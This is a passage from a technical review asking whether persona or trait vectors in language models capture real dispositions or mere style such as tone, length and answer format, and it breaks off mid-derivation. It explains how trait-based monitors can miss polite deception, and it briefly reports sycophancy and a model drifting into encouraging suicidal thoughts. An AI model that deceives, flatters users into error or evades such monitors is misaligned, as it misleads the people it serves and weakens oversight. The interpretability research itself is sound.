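# Do trait directions in language models capture character or surface style?

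## What a trait direction is and what it is taken to show

A trait direction is a vector in a language model's activation space, named after a character trait such as "evil", "sycophantic" or "risk-seeking". Researchers also call it a trait vector or persona vector. To obtain one, they have the model write some text that shows the trait and some that shows its opposite, then subtract the model's average activations during the second from its average activations during the first. They use the vector to measure how strongly the trait is present while the model writes, or to strengthen or weaken the trait without retraining.

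Chen and colleagues introduced the standard method in July 2025 in *Persona Vectors*, with sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts) and evil as their main examples. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied it to 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied it to 240 in *The Assistant Axis*. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gives the usual reading of this work, that traits have an internal representation that developers can monitor and control. But a model told to be evil differs from a model told to be kind in tone and vocabulary as well as in apparent aims, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. The method therefore does not rule out that a direction called "evil" mostly captures how a stage villain talks.

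### Activations, the residual stream and the difference in means

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, its activations. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that many of these studies use, the list has 3,584 entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a normalisation step, as

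$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_\ell)$$

Here MHA (multi-head attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token on its own. Layers only add to the stream, so it carries many kinds of information at once. Izawa and colleagues point out that knowledge, places, times and truthfulness are mixed there with whatever makes up a persona.

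To get a trait out of this mixture, researchers assemble a contrast set: a group $T$ of responses that express the trait and a group $N$ that suppress it. The trait direction is the difference in means,

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x)$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, averaged over the tokens of response $x$. Whatever the two groups share cancels. If both sides answer the same questions, for example, the subject matter of the questions largely drops out. Whatever differs systematically between the groups stays in. No term in the formula stands for the trait, and the name comes from the person who wrote the prompts.

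### The standard recipe

Chen and colleagues' procedure, as later papers restate it, starts from a short written description of the trait. A frontier model uses the description to write five pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the user's first message), forty questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring rubric. Twenty of the questions are used for extraction, and the other twenty are reserved for evaluation.

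In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), the positive prompt for empathy tells the model to respond with deep understanding and to reflect the person's emotions with compassion. The negative prompt tells it to stick to facts and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. One of the questions is how the model would support a close friend who has just lost a job.

The model then answers every extraction question under every prompt. Five pairs of prompts and twenty questions make 200 combinations, and *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original pipeline sampled ten responses for each. An LLM judge, a second language model, uses the rubric to score each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses the trait. Only responses that match their prompt are kept. Karny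 and colleagues kept those scoring above 50 on the positive side and below 50 on the negative side. This filter matters because models often don't follow the prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues built a simplified version without a judge, so their averages included answers that began by objecting that an AI has no personal experiences.

The last step is to average the activations over the response tokens, excluding the prompt and question, and take the difference in means. The system prompt still influences these activations because the model attends to it while producing each response token.

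This gives one vector per layer, so researchers have to choose a layer. Chen and colleagues tried every fourth one and settled on layer 20 of 28 for most traits in Qwen2.5-7B. The questions and prompts also vary between papers. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a version of the method with 240 questions, which gave 2,400 responses per trait. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) asked the model to act as fictional characters known for the trait, because using only the trait word tended to suppress answers for negative traits.

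### Reading a trait and steering with it

The projection score measures how far an activation $h$ lies along the direction:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A high score means that the model's state resembles its state when it was writing the trait-expressing responses. Karny and colleagues compute the score at the last token of a chatbot's system prompt to predict its personality before anyone talks to it. As a check, they had another model write 25 prompts per trait, at five requested levels of intensity, and measured how closely the scores followed the levels. The requested level accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variance in the score for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, a little over half for sycophancy, and 34 per cent for hallucination. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the directions captured tone best, since formality and funniness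 are easier to recognise from wording than a made-up fact is. But eight traits are too few to establish that, and Karny and colleagues offer other explanations, including that hallucination is hard to elicit consistently.

The practical case for projection also draws on evidence beyond synthetic prompts. Lu and colleagues built a related direction, the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average activations for many role-played characters from those for the model's default persona. They followed Llama 3.3 70B along this axis through a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress. The model drifted away from its default persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Holding the activations within their normal range along the axis mitigated this, so the axis tracked something relevant to harmful behavior, even if it is unclear what the axis represents.

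Holding activations in a range is a cousin of steering, in which one adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If $v$ is the raw difference in means, $\alpha = 1$ shifts the activation by the full difference between the two group averages. Zeng and colleagues use values up to 2.5. Other studies first rescale $v$ to a standard length, so values of $\alpha$ are not comparable between papers. Pushing too hard damages the text. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, saw grandiose language and occasional switches between English and Chinese at extreme strengths. Any sufficiently large push changes the output, so an experiment also needs a random vector of the same size as a control, to show how much of the effect is specific to the trait direction.

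### Disposition and stylistic correlate

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including those where the usual tone is absent. A stylistic correlate is a feature of the text, such as tone, length or vocabulary, that tends to accompany a trait but can occur without it. For example, a cautious investor may write in hedged, measured sentences, which are a stylistic correlate of caution. The disposition shows in what the investor buys, and would still show there if they wrote excitedly.

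Geng and colleagues describe personality as something observers attribute to a person based on how that person speaks and acts. So style in a trait direction is not necessarily a fault, and how much it matters depends on the trait.

Humour and warmth consist partly of style. An assistant that never phrases anything amusingly is not humorous, so a direction that makes its wording funnier has captured a good part of the trait. Extraversion is a mixed case. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) uses contrast prompts that ask for a "lively and sociable tone" on one side and a "calm and concise manner" on the other. These fairly describe how extraverts and introverts talk, but not what they choose to do. Risk-taking, malice and dishonesty don't depend on style in this way; a person can lie politely, for example. If a direction named "dishonest" tracks only a shifty manner, it has not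 captured the trait, and a monitor built on it will miss the fluent, courteous deception that an operator would most want to catch.

Researchers disagree about which traits count as character and which as surface style. Zeng and colleagues list sycophancy and hallucination among the "surface-stylistic" traits, next to sarcasm and hyperbole. Izawa and colleagues traced six personas, including evil and sycophancy, to just three attention heads (sub-units of a layer) in each of two models. They named these Style Modulation Heads because the heads change style while leaving factual content mostly unchanged. In ordinary use, though, sycophancy covers both gushing praise, which is a matter of style, and agreeing with a user who is wrong, which affects the answer the user gets. It therefore seems better to ask which part of a trait a direction carries than to classify the whole trait as character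 or style.

### Four claims a direction may support

Papers and their readers use trait directions to back claims of quite different strength:

1. The direction separates the two prompt groups.
2. Adding the direction changes how the model's text sounds.
3. Adding the direction changes what the model chooses.
4. The direction corresponds to a stable disposition.

By construction, the average projection score of group $T$ exceeds that of group $N$ by exactly $\lVert v \rVert$, which is positive even if the two groups come from splitting one set of responses at random. Separation is therefore informative only on text that was not used to extract the direction. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) ran a demanding version of this test with occupational roles in place of traits. They extracted each role's direction thirty times and checked whether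 each extraction lay closest to the average of its own role's other extractions. It always did, even for roles as similar as corporate lawyer and professor of corporate law.

A direction that separates groups well may still have little effect on the model's output. In the same study, steering raised the share of answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points on Qwen but by at most 7.0 on Llama, although both models' directions had passed the same tests. Similarly, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions for the Big Five personality traits worked as probes, but how well they steered depended heavily on context. Earlier studies conflict on whether good separation predicts good steering, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a geometric reason why it might not. Separability measures only the component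 along the direction, while the outcome of steering also depends on components at right angles to it.

Most of the published evidence concerns how the text sounds. In a typical experiment, researchers steer the model and report that an LLM judge gives its output a higher trait score. Showing that choices change requires a behavioural task, which scores the decision itself. Sun and Zhang built a direction for altruism and had the steered model play the Dictator Game, in which a player holding 100 dollars decides how much to give to a stranger. The average gift rose from 15 dollars to as much as 55, which is good evidence that a trait direction can change decisions as well as wording. When they steered with a direction for forgiveness, the judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but in several games its moves became less so. At high steering strength, the model talked about carefully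 rebuilding trust and then sent the other player a small, safe sum.

Success in one game does not establish a stable disposition. The tendency also has to reappear in tasks very different from the extraction prompts and persist when wording and tone change. As Kocielnik and colleagues point out, people who treat a direction or a questionnaire as a guide to character assume "that one disposition underlies what the model says and what it does". Their results on risk-taking show that a model's self-report and behaviour can differ.

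### Construct validity

Psychologists had already faced the same difficulty with questionnaires. A test called "anxiety" produces a number whether or not it measures anxiety. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after, and the classic treatments are Cronbach and Meehl (1955) and Campbell and Fiske (1959). Sampedro Mazon and colleagues apply this idea to directions in activation space. They observe that earlier work counted a direction as valid if it predicted or steered the behaviour it was named after, with no further test required.

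Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe two parts of construct validity in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same or a similar thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different things. No single result settles whether a measure has either one. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) follows the older literature in treating validation as continued testing.

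Geng and colleagues provide the most extensive convergent evidence for trait directions. They used tens of millions of volunteers' ratings of fictional characters to calculate how strongly each pair of 385 traits correlates in human judgement, then calculated the same correlations from the model's trait directions. The two sets of correlations matched at 0.77. On a subset of 220 traits, removing the characters' names from the extraction prompts lowered this figure from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still far above chance. The directions therefore relate to one another much as the traits do in human judgement. However, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, the human ratings record impressions of characters. A model can also represent the association between cruelty and selfishness without tending to be cruel or selfish itself.

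*PERSONA* (2026) gives a small example of a discriminant test. Its directions for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.60, but steering towards "nervous" raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by only 15.4. This separates the two traits fairly well, but it does not separate nervousness from a nervous style, because a nervous tone of voice would also differ from a careless one. A test of that distinction has to check the direction against tone, length and vocabulary as well as other traits.

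Measures can also agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues compared 56 AI benchmarks and found cases where benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Research on trait directions has a similar problem because the same LLM judge often selects the responses used to build a direction and then rates the steered output. GPT-4.1-mini did both in Sun and Zhang's study, and they list this overlap as a possible circularity among their limitations. If the judge scores a gentle tone as altruism, it will do so at both steps. The amount of money given away in the Dictator Game is better evidence because it does not depend on how generous the answer sounds.

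## How tone, length, topic and prompt wording enter the direction

To see how surface features get into the difference in means, suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is a sum of features. Feature $k$ has its own direction $u_k$, and response $x$ contains an amount $a_k(x)$ of it. Then

$$h(x) = \sum_k a_k(x)\,u_k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \sum_k \left(\bar a_k^{\,T} - \bar a_k^{\,N}\right) u_k$$

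where $\bar a_k^{\,T}$ and $\bar a_k^{\,N}$ are the average amounts in the trait-expressing and trait-suppressing groups. Each feature enters the trait direction in proportion to the gap between the groups, whether or not anyone intended it to. Collecting more responses does not help. It averages out chance variation, but if evil replies are harsher than kind ones, the gap in harshness is as large in ten thousand pairs as in a hundred.

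### An example with three features

This example uses invented numbers and three features: the trait itself (here, intent to harm), harshness of tone, and reply length. Each feature has a unit axis at right angles to the others. On average, the trait-expressing replies exceed the trait-suppressing ones by 1 on the trait axis, 2 on tone and 1 on reply length. The difference in means is then $v = (1, 2, 1)$, with norm $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$.

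The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how far they agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. Between $v$ and the trait axis it is

$$\cos(v, \text{trait}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.41$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. Tone makes up two thirds of the squared length of $v$, and the trait only a sixth.

Now consider two new replies. One is harmless but harsh and long, at $(0, 2, 1)$. The other is harmful but short and neutral in tone, at $(1, 0, 0)$. Their projection scores are

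$$s_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{0 + 4 + 1}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 2.04, \qquad s_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1 + 0 + 0}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.41$$

The harmless reply scores five times as high as the harmful one. If the average suppressing reply is at zero on all three axes, the average expressing reply scores 2.45, so a monitor with its threshold halfway between those two averages would flag the harmless reply and miss the harmful one. Steering has the same problem, because adding $v$ once changes tone twice as much as it changes the trait.

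Testing $v$ on held-out replies to the same kinds of prompt would not reveal any of this, because harm, harshness and length are still correlated in those replies, and $v$ separates the groups very well.

### Tone, length and topic

Some trait definitions include a tone. Izawa and colleagues define their "Passionate" persona partly by its "vivid, enthusiastic language", so a direction that captures enthusiastic wording captures part of the trait as they defined it. Their definition of "Evil" lists aims and acts, such as manipulation and causing suffering out of malice, but no manner of speaking.

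A model playing an evil character tends to adopt a theatrical manner too. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) includes two replies from Gemma-3-27B under the same evil persona prompt. Without steering, the model refuses the role and says that meaning comes from connection, growth and contribution. With steering, it opens with a stage direction describing a slow exhale and a quiet chuckle, then praises a betrayal "delivered with style". The replies differ in values, in theatricality and in whether the model refuses, and a direction computed from such pairs would include all three differences.

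Length enters the direction because many traits take more words to show than their opposites. An empathetic reply, for example, is usually longer than a curt one. *AmbiSteer* (2026) deals with a similar case in models that answer questions about images. It pairs a reply that asks for clarification or lists the possible readings of an ambiguous question with a reply that picks one reading. Both replies answer the same question about the same image, but they may differ so much in length and wording that the activation difference also reflects those features. Averaging over response tokens doesn't remove the effect of length, because only a long reply has activations from late in a text, where the model is elaborating or concluding.

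Length can be a very strong cue. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) sought to separate reasoning from recall, and first compared problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 with short factual questions from PopQA. Token count alone predicted very well which group a prompt came from, so the paper did not use that comparison as its final evidence.

Topic seems easier to control, because both groups can answer the same questions. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did this with occupational roles, to separate the role from the subject matter. But the answers also introduce topics. When asked about weekend plans, an evil persona may talk about victims while a kind one talks about friends. Subtracting the two groups' averages then removes the effect of the shared question but leaves the vocabulary of violence in the direction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists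 topic, writing style and length as irrelevant information that a simple difference of means can encode, and adds that imbalances can remain even in a deliberately balanced dataset.

The wording of an instruction can also affect the direction. Kocielnik and colleagues built one direction from a command to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible, which combines risk with a large number. After they removed surface cues of this sort, only 32 per cent of the effect of such task instructions on behaviour remained.

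### Templates and answer formats

A template is the fixed text into which researchers insert each item, such as a question followed by options A and B. The clearest measurements of this problem come from multiple-choice templates, because researchers can swap the letters without changing what the answers mean.

In an early study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them about personas. Each item had two options, one matching the trait and one not. The researchers computed the difference between the mean residual-stream activations for matching and non-matching options, taken at the token of the chosen option. They then steered the model on each test item at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded how much it preferred the trait-matching option. An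 item's steerability is the slope of this preference against steering strength, and a negative slope means that steering pushed the model the wrong way. On several datasets, almost half of the items had a negative slope.

Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the trait and, where the options were Yes and No, which word did. Steering still worked better for some assignments than for others. It was stronger on one dataset when the matching option was B, on another when it was A, and generally when it was Yes. The answer format explained much of the variation between items on some datasets, but most of the variation on others remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode spurious factors. However, averaging over perfectly balanced assignments would cancel any net preference for the letter A, so part of the bias may come from how the model reacts to the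 vector in different formats. They tested only multiple-choice questions, on two models that are now old.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, show what balancing does inside the average. They used about 700 pairs for each of six persona tasks, with Yes and No as the possible answers. For item $i$, they write the difference between the activation after the matching answer and the activation after the other one as

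$$\delta_i = \pm t + b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the part that relates to the behaviour, and $t$ is half the difference between the activations for the tokens Yes and No. The sign is positive if the matching answer is Yes, which depends only on the item's wording. An extravert would answer Yes to "I enjoy parties" and No to "I avoid parties", though the trait is the same.

Nguyen and colleagues call $t$ the answer-polarity axis. In their detailed analysis, the differences for every task fell into two clusters of 350, and the two clusters had the same members at all 32 layers. Matching and non-matching answers hardly separated along this axis, so it says almost nothing about the trait. It drops out of the mean only because the dataset has as many Yes items as No items. If a share $p$ of the matching answers were Yes, the mean would be

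$$v = (2p - 1)\,t + \bar b$$

At $p = 0.6$, the direction would contain a fifth of $t$. If the trait always went with agreement, which can easily happen by accident, the direction would contain all of $t$.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show what happens without balancing. Their main dataset, NormBank, classifies behaviour in a given social setting as taboo, normal or expected. In four models of seven to nine billion parameters, they extracted vectors with these labels always assigned to A, B and C in that order. They then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters on new items. A vector that carries the meaning "expected" should steer the model towards that label's new letter.

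The vectors mostly still steered the model towards the old letter. Under the original assignment, steering changed the relative log-likelihood of the two options by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. When all three labels moved to new letters, the effect towards the old letter was still 3.00 in one arrangement and 3.07 in the other. The effect towards the intended meaning was −0.33 and −0.97, slightly in the wrong direction. The vectors still steered towards the same position in the sequence after Gao and colleagues replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with numbers.

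They also isolated the part of each vector to which the choice of letter was most sensitive. This part held only 15.4 per cent of the squared length but produced 96.3 per cent of the old-letter effect by itself. A surface feature can therefore be a small part of a direction and still account for most of the measured effect. But on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, steering followed the meaning more than the letter.

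The standard recipe for trait directions uses free text rather than option letters, but its positive and negative prompts can still differ in format. If the positive prompts are commands and the negative ones are descriptions, for instance, the direction can encode that difference, just as Gao and colleagues' vectors encoded option letters.

### Answers the model already favours

Trait-expressing and trait-suppressing replies also differ in how likely the model was to give them. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference in likelihood matters more than the concept a direction is named after. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. According to the hypothesis, directions that researchers take to represent correctness, social bias or safety follow basin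 mass instead. Adding such a direction should then strengthen whichever answer the model already favoured.

To test this prediction, researchers used the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 base model and two benchmarks, BBQ for social bias and SafetyBench for safety. For each benchmark, they built a vector meant to favour correct answers by averaging the difference between correct and wrong answers. Steering with this unchanged vector favoured whichever answer the model had initially given more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

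Basin mass also affected the vectors at extraction. Yu and colleagues built one vector from 80 questions on which the model preferred the correct answer and another from 80 on which it preferred the wrong one. They subtracted wrong from correct both times, but in a two-dimensional projection the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.

Yu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. They trained some of them only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict to which of the two the model assigned the higher probability. On new questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, such a probe picked the correct answer 78 per cent of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50 per cent for ranking the answers by their average log-probability. The probe would look like a detector of correctness, even though its training data contained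 no correct answers.

How far this carries over to character traits is an open question, because Yu and colleagues did not test trait directions. The steering test covers one small base model with fixed lists of answers, and it concerns correctness, which is not a disposition. One conjecture is that a direction named "evil" partly means "a reply this model would not normally give", since a model trained to be helpful assigns a much higher probability to a kind reply than to a cruel one. If so, the direction would also respond to many unusual outputs that have nothing to do with malice.

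### The negative pole and the judge's filter

A trait direction depends as much on the replies that suppress the trait as on those that express it. *Persona Matters* (2026), like most studies that follow the standard recipe, uses a negative prompt that asks for the opposite of the trait. This subtracts the opposite's features from the direction. For example, a cruelty direction made by subtracting kind replies from cruel ones also reflects a lack of warmth, so a reply that is cold but not cruel will score as somewhat cruel.

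In the three-axis example, suppose half of the tone gap arose because the suppressing replies were unusually gentle. Replacing them with equally harmless replies in an ordinary tone would cut the gap from 2 to 1. The direction would become $(1, 1, 1)$, and its cosine with the trait axis would rise from 0.41 to 0.58, even though the trait and the positive prompts stayed the same.

Two versions of the Assistant Axis differ in how many role-played characters form the negative pole. Lu and colleagues used many, while *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes a direction that uses only five. The cosine between the two directions is 0.831, an angle of about 34 degrees, so they are clearly related but not interchangeable. The five characters came from the far end of the published axis, which ought to make the two directions more similar.

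The judge's filter is harder to omit, because replies that ignore the persona prompt would dilute the direction. But an LLM judge that treats a sinister tone as evidence of malice might give a theatrical villain 90 out of 100 and a polite, businesslike one 45. A cut-off of 50 would then remove the polite villain's replies, which would have helped to separate tone from malice. Removing them also widens the gap in tone.

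Lu and colleagues also used the judge to select traits. They kept a trait only if at least ten prompt pairs produced scores 50 or more points apart, which favours traits that a model can display conspicuously.

A wider separation between the groups doesn't seem to give better control. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no relation between the size of the activation difference and the trait scores of the steered output ($R^2 = 0.002$). This comparison was across behaviours, so it doesn't show whether a stricter filter would improve the direction for any one of them.

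### One description behind every step

The standard method derives its prompts, questions and scoring rubric from a single description of the trait, which makes it quick to apply to a new trait but also makes its evidence circular.

Izawa and colleagues, for example, define sycophancy as putting user satisfaction first "by emphasizing praise and agreement". A language model that works from this definition will write positive prompts that ask for praise, questions that invite it, and a rubric that rewards it. If the extracted direction captures only praise, it will still separate the groups, and steering with it will still raise the judge's score. The direction will pass every check, but the checks won't show whether the model would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user, which is the most damaging part of sycophancy.

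Sycophancy, for example, is then defined only as whatever distinguishes two sets of replies that came from the same one-paragraph description. Reserving half of the questions for evaluation guards against a direction that works only on the extraction questions, but the same description shaped the reserved questions too. *PERSONA* partially checks this dependence by changing the language model that writes the contrasting prompts. Performance on a separate personality benchmark stayed strong even when small open models wrote them, so the results don't depend on one model's phrasing. They may still depend on the description, since another model would follow it just as faithfully.

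*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on two models and five traits in which many geometrically different vectors produced the same behaviour. The vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction, so they were useful for control. But because many different vectors can do this, one vector's success is weak evidence that it represents the concept it is named after. A criterion that doesn't depend on the trait description would help, such as a task with a right answer or a choice that requires the model to give something up.

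### Writing a cleaner contrast set

Researchers can remove many of these differences before extraction, while they are writing the contrast set. The simplest way is to give both sides the same questions in the same template. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 prompt pairs per behaviour. In each pair, one prompt expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it, and both use the same template. If the format has fixed answers, each answer should represent the trait equally often. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should also test the finished direction in a format that wasn't used to build it.

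If both sides of the three-axis example have the same average length and tone, only the trait gap remains, and $v = (1, 0, 0)$. The table shows the scores of the same two replies under increasingly careful matching.

| Contrast set | Direction | Cosine with trait axis | Score of harsh, long, harmless reply | Score of harmful reply in neutral tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | (1, 2, 1) | 0.41 | 2.04 | 0.41 |
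| Length matched | (1, 2, 0) | 0.45 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| Length matched, tone gap cut to 0.5 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Length and tone matched | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Matching length alone achieves little here because tone was the larger problem. In the third row, the direction has a cosine of 0.89 with the trait, which most people would call good, but the harmless reply still scores as high as the harmful one. The harmless reply is very harsh, so even a small remaining tone component is enough to raise its score that far. Researchers therefore need to match the two sides closely and should measure tone and length in the replies they obtain, since a model may not follow the instruction to write both sides alike.

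Matching prompts after they are written can leave few usable examples. *Beyond Fixed Directions* paired its reasoning and recall prompts by token length, which made the lengths almost equal but left only 20 examples. Requesting the same length and register on both sides from the start, such as about 100 words of plain prose, wastes fewer examples. For malice, this means requesting replies that do harm in an ordinary voice.

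Matching can go further, with the two sides differing in a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) puts 100 subjects per concept into a fixed sentence, giving pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Length, topic and syntax cancel, but every sentence on the happy side contains the word "happy", so the direction can encode that word along with the idea of happiness. These sentences also describe someone else's mood, which isn't the same as the model acting on a disposition of its own.

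Vocabulary is hard to remove completely because some words are part of how the trait is expressed. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds directions for honesty and refusal from lists of associated words, with filters that delete the target word and its grammatical variants. The researchers switched off a further filter for near-synonyms for these behaviours because it removed legitimate clues, such as "truthful" for honesty. The other filters left about 165 of the 500 list pairs for each contrast.

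Nadaf (2026) kept the whole response constant in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes a response under a neutral system prompt. It then processes that response twice, once after a system prompt that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that presents the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response tokens are identical, their tone, length and vocabulary cancel exactly, leaving only the effect of the system prompt on how the model processes them. That effect may include traces of the words "reckless" and "cautious", since the model can still attend to them.

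Holding style constant is one strategy, and varying it independently of the trait is another. For malice and tone, this takes four groups of replies: harmful and harsh, harmful and gentle, harmless and harsh, harmless and gentle. The trait direction is the average of the two differences that hold tone fixed:

$$v_{\text{trait}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{\text{harmful, harsh}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, harsh}}) + (\mu_{\text{harmful, gentle}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, gentle}})\right]$$

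In the three-axis example, each bracket gives $(1, 0, 0)$ if length is equal throughout. Subtracting gentle from harsh at each level of harm also gives a direction for tone from the same four groups. Comparing the two brackets is a useful check, because if they point in quite different directions, the model has no single direction for malice that holds across tones, and the average would hide this.

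*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) gives the theoretical reason for such designs. If a method recovers the underlying concepts only up to a linear mixture, each steering vector it produces can change every concept at once. Undoing the mixture requires pairs of samples for each concept that differ only in that concept.

Nadaf built separate contrasts for persona, style and topic, with equally varied prompts for each. For each contrast, he extracted a small set of directions shared by four unrelated subject areas. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap and chance is about 0.0016, the persona directions overlapped the style directions at 0.182 and the topic directions at 0.097. The overlap with style was well above chance, but about 82 per cent of the persona structure lay outside the style directions. This is good evidence that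 a carefully built contrast can capture something other than style, but it comes from a single model and depends on which styles the comparison included. Nadaf's example of a style contrast is formal against casual register, which is quite different from the menacing style of a stage villain.

The last choice is the negative pole, and several are better than one. If the contrast for malice includes replies that are kind, neutral, stern, or sarcastic but harmless, no single opposite determines what goes into the direction. The stern and sarcastic replies are especially useful because they share the harsh tone without the harm. *AutoLexSteer* contrasts each target with three other words and averages the resulting vectors. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures the target from the mean of all the classes in the dataset instead of from one neutral class. The positive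 examples can vary too. For one of its "evil" directions, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) pools character descriptions, everyday dialogues and short stories, which reduces the influence of any one form's style.

Tone is part of warmth and humour, so for those traits it makes more sense to match length and topic but not tone. For any trait, researchers can match only the features they have thought of, and few would have listed the prior probability of the answer before Yu and colleagues measured it.

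## Checking that the same trait gives the same direction

Even a well-matched contrast set yields only one vector, which may depend a lot on the particular replies, prompts and questions used to extract it. To find out how much, researchers can change one part of the setup at a time, extract the direction again and measure the cosine between the old and new vectors. The table lists five changes, from smallest to largest.

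| Change | What it may mean if the direction moves |
|---|---|
| Sample new replies to the same prompts | There are too few replies, or they vary too much, for the average to settle. The other comparisons then mean little. |
| Reword the prompts | The direction partly encodes the wording of the instructions. |
| Ask about other subjects | It partly encodes subject matter, or the model shows the trait differently in different subjects. |
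| Change the answer format | It partly encodes the format, such as multiple choice or dialogue. |
| Give the model another persona | It holds only for the persona used during extraction, which is usually the default assistant. |

Whether a cosine is high depends on the baseline. Two random vectors in 3,584 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so 0.3 is far above chance. But directions from the same model can overlap considerably regardless of what they represent, so the cosine between directions for different traits is a better baseline.

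### Repeating the extraction

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran several of these checks on their directions for six occupational roles, including corporate lawyer, professor of corporate law, general professor, cashier and athlete.

Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the fields of the other roles. For each question $i$, the researchers took the model's activation when answering as role $r$ and subtracted its activation when answering the same question under its default prompt:

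$$\tilde h_{r,i} = h_{r,i} - h_{\text{default},i}$$

This removes what the question itself contributes, along with the model's usual way of answering it. An LLM judge rated how well each answer fitted the role, from 0 to 3. Answers rated 2 or 3 counted in proportion to their rating, and the rest dropped out. Finally, the researchers averaged the answers inside and outside the role's own field separately and gave the two averages equal weight:

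$$v_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_{r,\text{in}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_{r,\text{out}}$$

Without this step, the 75 outside questions would have dominated the direction.

They repeated the whole procedure 30 times for each role and at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words. The table gives the main results at temperature 1. Its ranges are across roles or, for the angles, across neighbouring layers.

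| Measure at temperature 1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between repeated extractions of one role | 0.915 to 0.977 | 0.907 to 0.954 |
| Angle between corporate lawyer and law professor | 49° to 53° | 37° |
| Angle between general professor and law professor | 54° to 58° | 42° |
| Cosine between inside-field and outside-field directions, same role | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| The same cosine, different roles | 0.37 | 0.55 |
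| Rise in answers fully in role when steering | 22.8 points | 0.2 points |

The repeated extractions agreed closely. They agreed even more closely at temperature 0, but the model gives almost the same answers each time at that setting, so this is not independent evidence. The researchers also split the 30 extractions at random into two halves of 15 and compared the averages of the halves, which agreed at 0.993 or above on both models.

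That last figure sounds more impressive than it is. Suppose each extraction is a fixed vector plus random noise that differs every time, and let $\rho$ be the typical cosine between two extractions. The cosine between two averages of $n$ extractions is then about

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

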